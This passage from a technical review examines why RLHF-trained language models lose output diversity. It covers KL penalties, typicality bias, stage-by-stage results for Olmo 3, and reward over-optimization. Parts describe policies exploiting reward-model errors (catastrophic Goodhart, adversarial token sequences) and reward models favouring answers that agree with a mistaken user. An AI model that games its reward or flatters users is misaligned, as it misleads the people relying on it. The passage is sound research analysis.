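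Without a KL penalty, the speed of the collapse depends on the rewards. If every answer gets the same reward, no answer is better than average and exact updates change nothing. If good answers get a reward of 1 and bad answers get 0, each good answer has an advantage equal to the total probability of the bad answers. That advantage shrinks as the bad answers become less likely, so the more common good answer's gains slow down. The exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe requires the difference between the updates to persist.

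Random sampling during training can also cause collapse. Dang and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, REINFORCE and GRPO will eventually settle on one good option if the updates are small enough. Under REINFORCE, each successful sample makes the chosen option more likely next time, so even among equally common options, chance determines which one gets ahead. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' path-finding task, a model trained without the penalty kept losing variety after reaching 100% training accuracy and eventually produced only one path for each pair of points.

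An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a weak KL penalty may not prevent a loss of diversity in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number. In most cases it was 1, which the original model already produced more often.

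Typicality bias in a reward model can't be the cause, because a simple rule assigned the rewards. The KL-regularized optimum doesn't explain the result either, because with equal rewards, ideal training would preserve the original odds between 1 and 2 in every run, yet some runs favored 1 and others favored 2. More likely, random updates and feedback moved the policies away from those odds, and the small β pulled them back only weakly.

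Sinha and colleagues demonstrate a related effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training, then sent nearly all samples to the destination with more paths, despite an entropy bonus. If the bonus applied to whole paths and training reached its optimum, equally rewarded paths would be equally likely, and the destinations would receive samples in a ratio of 5 to 1. The actual split was much more uneven, which again suggests that the training process added to the concentration.

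They also trained language models with a KL penalty on reasoning problems that have many valid solutions. Samples from the GRPO-trained models recovered 16% of the solutions in causal inference, 32% in 3D reconstruction and 9.5% in a genetics-inspired logic task. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred raised these rates to 44%, 90% and 61%, which shows that standard GRPO left many reachable solutions unexplored. But the results compare only trained models, so they don't show how much variety the models had before training.

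### Comparing the assumptions

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from different baselines, rewards and values of β.

| Study | Baseline for diversity | Rewards | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | All good answers have high probability | Equal | Any positive β | Rare good answers stay rare |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | All good answers have high probability | Slightly unequal | β well below the reward gap | The highest-scoring answer dominates |
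| Xiao and colleagues | People's preferences | Fitted to preferences | Mainly β = 1 | The reference policy distorts the proportions |
| Dang and colleagues | Initial proportions | Equal among good options | Positive β, if training converges | Proportions stay the same |
| Wang and colleagues | Variety of valid paths | Equal for all valid paths | Positive λ | Some variety survives, at a cost in accuracy |
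| Sinha and colleagues | Probability proportional to reward | Equal or unequal | None in the main theorem | Common answers gain on equally good rare ones |

Sinha and colleagues' baseline, which makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, is hard to apply to RLHF. Under this baseline, two answers with rewards of 1 and 2 should have probabilities of one third and two thirds, but adding 10 to both rewards makes the target almost even. A Bradley-Terry reward model has an arbitrary zero point, so its scores don't determine a unique target.

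To test for typicality bias, researchers should therefore check whether training changed the relative odds of equally good answers, not whether those answers are equally common. If the reward is unbiased and training reaches the optimum, the odds should stay the same. If the reward favors typical text, the log odds should move toward γ times their original value.

The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe could produce a similar change in a short run. Repeating the run with different seeds would show how much of the change is due to chance. Training for longer under the same fixed reference policy would show whether the odds return to their original values or stay sharper.

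## At which stage of training do real models lose diversity?

A double preference can reduce variety only when training uses both a reference policy and preference data that favor typical text. Supervised fine-tuning uses neither, because the model only learns to imitate example responses. If the double preference is a major cause of mode collapse, real models should lose much of their variety later, during DPO or RLHF.

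Finding the stage where diversity drops requires a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from every stage of training, but many developers release only a base model and a finished one. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B. The chat version wrote less varied customer profiles, and its next-token predictions had lower entropy. Mohammadi suspected RLHF, but Meta had also used supervised fine-tuning on the chat version, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

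### Measures of variety

Lexical diversity is the variety of words and phrases in a set of responses. Semantic diversity is the variety of their meanings. Researchers usually estimate it by converting each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averaging the distance between pairs of embeddings. The effective number of distinct outputs expresses variety as a count, so 16 identical responses count as 1 and 16 unrelated ones count as 16.

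These measures can disagree. Ten paraphrases of the same joke have high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity. All three also count mistakes as variety, so a model that makes fewer errors can appear to have lost diversity.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. They studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each from Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 responses and removed any written-out reasoning before measuring diversity.

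The checkpoints form three lines that share a base model. Think models reason in writing before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly. They start from the fine-tuned Think model and train on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then go through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked answers. RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO and are trained with RL directly from the base model.

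The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Creative writing | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
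| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting code output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

The finished Olmo Think and Instruct models keep 38% and 34% of the base model's semantic diversity, respectively. The effective number of distinct outputs falls from about 3.4 to 1.8. In both lines, the largest average loss occurs during supervised fine-tuning, before the models learn from any preference pairs.

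The Instruct figure of −38% includes a partial recovery. The Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's diversity, and its own fine-tuning raised this to 62%. The broader data evidently restored some of the diversity that the two-teacher data had removed.

DPO is the only stage of Olmo 3 at which a double preference could act directly, because it trains on preference pairs and uses a reference policy. DPO removed about 37% of the diversity that remained after fine-tuning in the Instruct line and 11% in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the Think model having little diversity left before DPO. But the preference data also differ. The Instruct data include pairs judged by a GPT model, and model judges can favor predictable text. Training the Think model on the Instruct pairs would help separate these explanations,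 but the study did not include that run.

In creative writing, where typicality bias should matter most, both lines lost about half of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning but less than 10% during DPO. The largest DPO losses came in news summaries and code prediction.

The final reinforcement learning stage can't involve the double preference, because it has no KL penalty and its rewards come from automatic checks. This stage slightly increased average diversity in the Think line and slightly reduced it in the Instruct line. On grade-school math, however, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line, so a large loss is possible without a KL penalty or a reward model that favors typical text.

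The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge model rated their stories better than the base model's only about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty may help preserve variety, but none of the Olmo runs they studied used a penalty during reinforcement learning for comparison.

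The paper also tests whether the reasoning format itself narrows the answers, by making the Think models answer without reasoning. It reports no recovery of diversity on any task, but its diversity scores for summaries rise from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts and from 0.09 to 0.22 for news articles. The quality of the summaries falls sharply, so the extra variety may consist largely of worse summaries.

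### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right ones?

A typicality bias should narrow the choice among good answers. To see how much of the diversity loss comes from this narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity separately among correct responses for six tasks with checkable answers. The table gives their semantic diversity scores for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop among correct responses by the drop among all responses.

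| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of drop remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
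| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety came from removing wrong answers, while on IFEval nearly all of it came from correct answers becoming more alike. The paper's text gives similar shares for this narrowing on most tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for math and under 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP it gives 38%, but the share calculated from the scores is 62%, so the 38% may be the share due to removing wrong answers.

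These comparisons include only prompts with at least two correct responses. The base model solves fewer problems, so its scores come partly from a different and probably easier set of prompts.

Counting only correct answers also changes the stage at which some of the diversity is lost. In the Instruct line, diversity among correct algebra answers was 0.119 in the base model and 0.110 after supervised fine-tuning, but only 0.067 after DPO. For geometry, it fell from 0.145 to 0.140 and then to 0.082. These are the Olmo 3 results that best fit a loss caused by preference training. A typicality bias could explain them, but so could any other small reward difference between correct answers. On IFEval, however, nearly all the loss of diversity among correct answers happened during supervised fine-tuning.

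### More varied words, more similar meanings

Vocabulary often became more varied as responses grew more similar in meaning. The finished Think model scored higher than the base model on lexical diversity in 10 of the 15 tasks. In creative writing, the lexical score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the lexical gain reflects the sampling temperature of 0.6 used for all models. At its recommended temperature of 1, the base model scored 0.36, still far below the Think model's 0.80.

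DPO contributed to this pattern. In the Instruct line, it raised the lexical score for creative writing from 0.72 to 0.80 and lowered the semantic score from 0.28 to 0.23. A simple reward for likely wording should have made the wording less varied. A sharpening exponent on whole responses works against ideas that a model can express in many ways, so it should also leave fewer wordings for each idea.

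But the lexical score pools phrases from all 16 responses, so a richer vocabulary within each response can raise it even when the responses are similar. A reward model could also prefer typical ideas without preferring typical words, and word-by-word likelihood would be a poor measure of that bias.

### Why imitation can narrow a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match the distribution of its examples, so it should reduce variety when the examples are less varied than the model's own responses. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in stories that begin "Once upon a time". They measured variety as the entropy of labels that a judge model gave to features such as location, genre and the main character's name. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, variety increased with model size among base models but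 decreased with size among instruction-tuned models.

The official instruction-tuned models had also gone through preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues isolated it by fine-tuning models themselves. Diversity fell as they added examples, and models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely were less diverse. The researchers conclude that the model copies the narrow range of subjects in the data along with the style of answering.

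If this explanation is right, more varied examples should have the opposite effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this with four instruction-tuned models and people's answers to three large surveys. It divided the chance that two independent answers from a model match by the same chance for people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough fine-tuning on human answers, all four came close to 1.

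In a second experiment, on programming solutions, the models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, some below the human level and some above it, and fine-tuning moved them toward 1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always cause collapse. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in these probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that matches varied data closely enough must be varied too.

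Other models wrote much of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and OpenAI had trained one of them, GPT-4, with RLHF. If a typicality bias had narrowed those models' responses, Olmo 3 could have lost diversity by imitating them, before any preference training of its own. The early loss shows that Olmo 3's own preference training didn't cause it, but the preference training of the models that wrote its data may still have contributed.

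Losing diversity early can also make a later double preference for typical text more harmful. Suppose supervised fine-tuning moves two equally good answers from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%. Sharpening with an exponent of 1.5 would then reduce the rarer answer to under 4%, compared with about 35% if it had still been at 40%. The KL penalty can't restore the original proportions because it measures divergence from the fine-tuned model.

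Heavy fine-tuning can leave very little variety for later stages to preserve. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that the average entropy per token was 0.184 after moderate fine-tuning and 0.024 after excessive fine-tuning. The model's success rate on competition math problems barely changed, rising from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the gain from trying several times fell from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points.

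### Losses in classic RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early, often-cited comparison that uses the classic combination of a learned reward model, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, which Olmo 3 doesn't use. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model based on human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied in both wording and meaning than those of the supervised fine-tuned model it started from.

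A third measure, based on whether the summaries imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference, and neither did initial tests on general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their metrics work better on short outputs than on long ones.

They also measured variety across summaries of different posts, which RLHF reduced slightly. Using the same reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model didn't reduce this variety in wording or meaning. They conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop. However, choosing among 16 samples optimizes much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, so a mild bias in the reward model could have little effect on the chosen summaries but a larger one during reinforcement learning.

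*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports similar losses in four newer models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Its similarity scores imply that standard RLHF removed 23% to 47% of the fine-tuned models' semantic diversity on Reddit summaries, and 25% to 37% on general instructions. Wording also became less varied in seven of the eight comparisons, unlike in Olmo 3's creative writing. The semantic losses are about as large as the Instruct line's 37% loss at DPO, which is also relative to the fine-tuned model.

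The training used both a learned reward model and a KL penalty, so a double preference for typical text could have contributed to all of these losses. The Reddit summaries come from TL;DR, where Zhang and colleagues appear to have found the weakest association between human preferences and likelihood. If typicality bias were the main cause, the loss should be smaller for these summaries than for the instruction data, but it is larger, averaging about 35% compared with 29%. This is only weak evidence against the typicality explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways.

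Other researchers have found the loss at different stages. Peeperkorn and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures the diversity of next-token predictions and of complete outputs separately, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. The answer can therefore depend on how diversity is measured as well as on the data.

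Models can also lose diversity during self-distillation, in which a copy of the model acts as its teacher. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through networks of concepts. Self-distilled models explored fewer kinds of path than models trained with GRPO, and they rarely solved new problems when given extra attempts. When the researchers removed links from the easy routes, the self-distilled models failed completely. Both methods included a KL penalty, so the difference came from the feedback rather than the presence of a penalty.

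### Experiments that vary the penalty or the reward

The cause would be clearer if researchers changed the KL coefficient, β, or the reward's typicality bias and held everything else fixed. Several have changed β, with conflicting results. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries generated for the same post became less varied. When Sun and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma 2B, variety increased, but the reward model's scores fell.

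In theory, a stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model, whether or not the reward favors typical text. The result from Sun and colleagues matches this prediction, but the one from Kirk and colleagues does not. Researchers can therefore learn little about typicality bias from changing β unless they also compare answers of equal quality.

*SuperHF* (2023) tested a wider range of KL penalties, from 0 to 0.5, using a method that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised updates guided by a reward model. Without the penalty, the model gave very similar responses. At 0.35, its responses were almost as varied as the base model's, and the reward was slightly lower. A strong penalty can therefore preserve variety, but a reward model with any strong preference could produce the same pattern.

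In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained separate copies of each model toward opposite sides of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. Under all three methods, the trained side became dominant, even when the original model leaned the other way. Training can therefore cause collapse by consistently favoring the less typical side, not only by favoring familiar answers.

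With DPO and RLHF, weaker regularization also made the models worse at giving the opposite answer when instructed to. In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues calculated the training objective exactly over the answer options instead of sampling responses, so sampling noise can't explain the RLHF result.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) comes closest to testing a reward for typical text. It rewarded models for measures of their own confidence, with a KL coefficient of either 0 or 0.005. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the penalty moderately slowed the collapse, leaving longer responses and higher entropy at the end of training than without it. The match is imperfect because the reward depends on confidence under a changing policy rather than likelihood under a fixed reference policy, and it has no separate component for true utility.

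As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied a learned reward model's typicality bias while holding everything else fixed. An experiment could add α log π_ref to a learned reward, train with and without the term at two values of β, and compare answers that people rate as equally good. Without the term, an otherwise unbiased reward should leave the odds between such answers the same as under π_ref at both values of β once training converges. With the term and α = 0.05, the log odds should become 1.5 times as large as under π_ref at β = 0.1 and twice as large at β = 0.05.

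## Does favoring typical text make answers bland or overcautious, and what does it protect against?

A model can repeat itself across answers even when none of them is poor. Someone who asks for one bedtime story may be happy with one about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, but someone who asks for thirty will notice how often he comes back. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes similar repetition across 100 continuations that GPT-4 wrote for a short story by Franz Kafka, though a single continuation may seem fresh.

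When the reward model and the KL penalty both favor typical text, they concentrate probability on the likeliest responses, so the model should repeat itself more across responses. Individual answers get worse only if the likeliest responses are also dull. Dullness has no agreed measure, so researchers have counted or compared narrower features, such as stock plots, recurring names and vague wording.

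### Stock plots and recurring names

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared the plots of human stories from a Reddit writing forum with those of stories language models wrote for the same prompts. Annotators judged which of two stories was closer in narrative to a third. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones. This held across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training, so the result doesn't show that RLHF in particular is the cause.

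Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models for 20,000 stories with simple prompts such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. To find where these words came from, they counted them in contemporary novels and in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the four models. The table gives occurrences per million words.

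| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Web fiction, pretraining | Fiction, post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

As with "delve", a frequency bias can't explain such rare words, but a typicality bias could if supervised fine-tuning had already made them common. Suppose the reference policy names the hero Elias in 10% of stories and uses each of 90 other names in 1%. If we ignore the rest of the story, a sharpening exponent of 1.5 raises Elias's share to 26%, and an exponent of 2 raises it to 53%.

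The training data fit this account only loosely. The 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. However, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair, so the figures don't show whether the preferred stories used these words more than the rejected ones. They also didn't retrain the model with any of this data removed, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. They suggest instead that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and toward the few safe stories that remain.

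Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names alone, in 44,782 stories that 20 models wrote in four languages. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the number of named characters. With ordinary prompting, this chance averaged 7.3%, about the same as if a model drew names evenly from a list of 14. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters.

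In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names is among the five most popular names in the civil registry. In French, Leo leads both lists, but it accounts for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of births. The researchers mention typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, but they didn't compare training stages, so their results can't show whether RLHF or an earlier stage caused the concentration on a few names.

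Their work also illustrates that repetition may matter little to someone reading one story. They developed a way of choosing names that cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. Three annotators compared 12 of the resulting stories with ordinary ones without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they judged the new names more natural in 6 of 8 pairs but the ordinary story more creative in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, though a test this small could easily miss a real preference.

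### Vague wording

Vagueness can make a single answer worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as replacing a few specific claims with many non-specific ones, such as the claim that exercise "supports health". Most of their test questions for vagueness were about language-processing research, where a useful answer needs detail.

The four reward models scored the vague answer higher much more often than people chose it. As with jargon, they matched the human majority less than half the time. Three commercial models used as judges had a similar bias toward vague answers.

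Across all five features in the study, which also include length, lists and flattery, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Training a policy against such a reward model could well make its answers vaguer than people want. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy, so this effect is inferred from the reward model's choices.

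### Two meanings of conservatism

A policy can be called conservative because it stays close to the reference policy. The formula for the biased optimum predicts this kind of conservatism, because with the bias an unusual answer needs an advantage of (α + β) ln k instead of β ln k. In everyday use, a conservative answer is one that hedges, adds warnings or refuses. We can infer from the formula only that this kind of caution will become more common if it was already typical.

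Suppose a hedged answer and a direct answer are equally good, and the sharpening exponent is 2. If the reference policy hedges 70% of the time, the best policy hedges 84% of the time. If the reference policy hedges 30% of the time, the best policy hedges 16%. The same calculation applies to refusals.

Tests suggest that many reward models penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on answers to questions about math, common sense and general knowledge. The hedged version of each answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the direct version began "The answer is". The researchers argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

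All five models broke this order by significantly preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. These reward models therefore don't favor caution in general, and they would reward a policy trained against them for sounding confident.

The result isn't evidence against typicality bias. Fein and colleagues didn't measure how likely the two openings were, and the direct one may be more typical of answers to quiz questions. They also tested only one form of hedge, on questions with checkable answers, so reward models may score warnings in medical advice or refusals of dangerous requests differently.

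These reward models seem to favor vague answers but disfavor hedged ones. "Exercise supports health" is vague but confident, while "I think the capital is Ulaanbaatar, but I'm not sure" is specific but hedged. If both findings carry over to trained policies, those policies will probably give confident generalities rather than timid answers.

### Why unlikely text is risky

Favoring typical text could also be useful, because reward models are unreliable on text far from their training data. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any response that scores well, including those that score well by mistake.

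Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much less accurate a reward model is on responses with implausible tokens. They paired responses that policies produced during RLHF with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and used a stronger reward model to judge which was better. The original reward model picked the better response 75.91% of the time when the responses contained only tokens that its training data made plausible in context, but 58.10% of the time, not far above chance, when they contained implausible tokens. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on.

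Part of the gap may instead arise because the policy has already optimized responses from late in training against the reward model, which may make them harder to score accurately whatever their wording. Dai and colleagues define plausibility by the reward model's training data, not the reference policy. The two should agree best when the reference policy wrote the responses in the preference data. Where they differ, a KL penalty keeps the policy away from some good responses that the reward model could have scored accurately, which is why Dai and colleagues consider the penalty too conservative.

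### Reward over-optimization

The classic measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labeled comparisons for training smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers optimized policies against the proxies. As in the early work on summaries, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

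R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak farther from the initial policy. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the initial policy, but it made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the extra conservatism from typicality bias would help mainly when training would otherwise go too far.

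Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely go with a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, moving farther brings no more gain and risks over-optimization. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. Leaving constants aside, 500 times as much data therefore supports only about twice the divergence and 40% more gain.

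In experiments over this range of M, the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, although log M itself often fit nearly as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training policies, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. If the result carries over to real RLHF, even a very large preference dataset lets a policy move only a little farther from the reference policy, so staying close to it remains worthwhile.

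Other researchers doubt that distance from the reference model is the right thing to control. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty shrinks the set of policies considered, but training still optimizes the same flawed reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that penalizing large gradients limited exploitation of reward errors better than a KL penalty did.

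### Errors too large for the penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the KL penalty's protection depends on how often extreme reward errors occur. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially fast as their size grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a policy gives probability 5/t to responses that the reward model overrates by t. This adds about 5 to the policy's average reward for any t. The table shows the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy under two assumptions about how rare such responses are in the reference policy.

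| Size of error (t) | Heavy tail: reference probability 1/t² | Light tail: reference probability e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007 | 5.0 |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn a large reward with almost no KL penalty by very rarely producing an extremely overrated response. Its other responses can stay the same, so true utility need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and if true utility is itself light-tailed and has no upper bound.

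A reward bias toward typical text has a similar weakness. It subtracts α from the reward for each unit drop in log-likelihood, so an error that grows faster than the log-likelihood falls will outweigh it.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for an ordinary response, but its log-probability under Llama 2's chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward and diverge from the chat model by 13.4 nats. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.13, far more than the gain. Starling scored this sequence highly despite any preference it had for likely text, so the protection in this example comes from the KL penalty.

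In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in training. They made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256, but the ranking of responses stays the same. Under a KL penalty, the score from a separate, stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept increasing. A regularizer that penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily kept the stronger model's score much steadier.

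The researchers present this as a stress test, since ordinary reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. In a second experiment, the policy exploited weaknesses in an unaltered reward model. Extreme rewards appeared there too, and the KL penalty again failed to stop the two scores from diverging.

Favoring likely text also does little to prevent errors that look ordinary. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. A fluent answer that agrees with a mistaken user can be quite typical, so the KL penalty and a reward model's bias toward typical text would do little to prevent it.

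### When the protection is worth its cost

To see what the bias adds to the penalty, suppose a reference policy gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 39.9%, and a worthless answer 0.1%. The reward model scores the worthless answer 1 point too high.

| Setting | First good answer | Second good answer | Worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, no bias | 2.6% | 1.7% | 95.7% |
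| β = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 66.5% | 29.4% | 4.1% |
| β = 0.27, no bias | 57.7% | 38.4% | 3.9% |

At β = 0.1, the typicality bias protects the policy from the reward model's mistake. A stronger penalty with an unbiased reward protects it equally well and keeps the good answers at their original odds of about 3 to 2, while the bias widens them to more than 2 to 1. However, the stronger penalty requires a larger advantage from any unusual answer, 0.27 ln k instead of 0.20 ln k. Both methods would treat a brilliant answer with a reference probability of 0.1% and a true advantage of 1 exactly as they treat the worthless one.

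When a question has one right answer, losing variety hardly matters, and the added protection is worth having if that answer is already likely. Factual summaries are a reasonable example, because many of their errors are hard to check automatically and few readers want several versions. The protection is less necessary for math and code, where automatic checks can often replace the learned reward model.

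The protection backfires when a common mistake is more likely than the truth. If the reference policy gives a popular misconception a 60% probability and the correct answer 5%, the correct answer needs a reward advantage of about 0.25 to become equally likely at β = 0.1. With α = 0.1 as well, it needs about 0.50.

The bias does the most harm in tasks with many good answers, such as writing stories or jokes and suggesting gifts. Developers usually depend on a learned reward model for these tasks, so they still need protection against its errors. Raising β is a better way to get that protection than keeping the bias, because a stronger KL penalty doesn't favor the most typical of several equally good answers any more than the reference policy already did.

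## Can the bias be removed from the reward?

No value of β undoes a typicality bias, so the obvious alternative is to correct the reward itself. Researchers who knew how strongly a reward model favors typical text could subtract that amount from every score:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − α̂ log π_ref(y | x)

To obtain α̂, they would measure how much the score rises with log-likelihood among equally good responses. Training already computes log π_ref for the KL penalty, so the correction would cost almost nothing. It changes the sharpening exponent to

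γ = 1 + (α − α̂)/β

An exact estimate returns γ to 1, and equally good answers then keep the odds that the reference policy gave them.

### What can go wrong with subtraction

The correction would be wrong if it mixed up units. The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 applies to the average log-likelihood per token. For 200-token answers, this corresponds to 0.00285 per nat of the whole response's log-likelihood. The table assumes a reward model with exactly this bias.

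| α̂ subtracted, per nat of the whole response | γ at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.03 | 1.29 |
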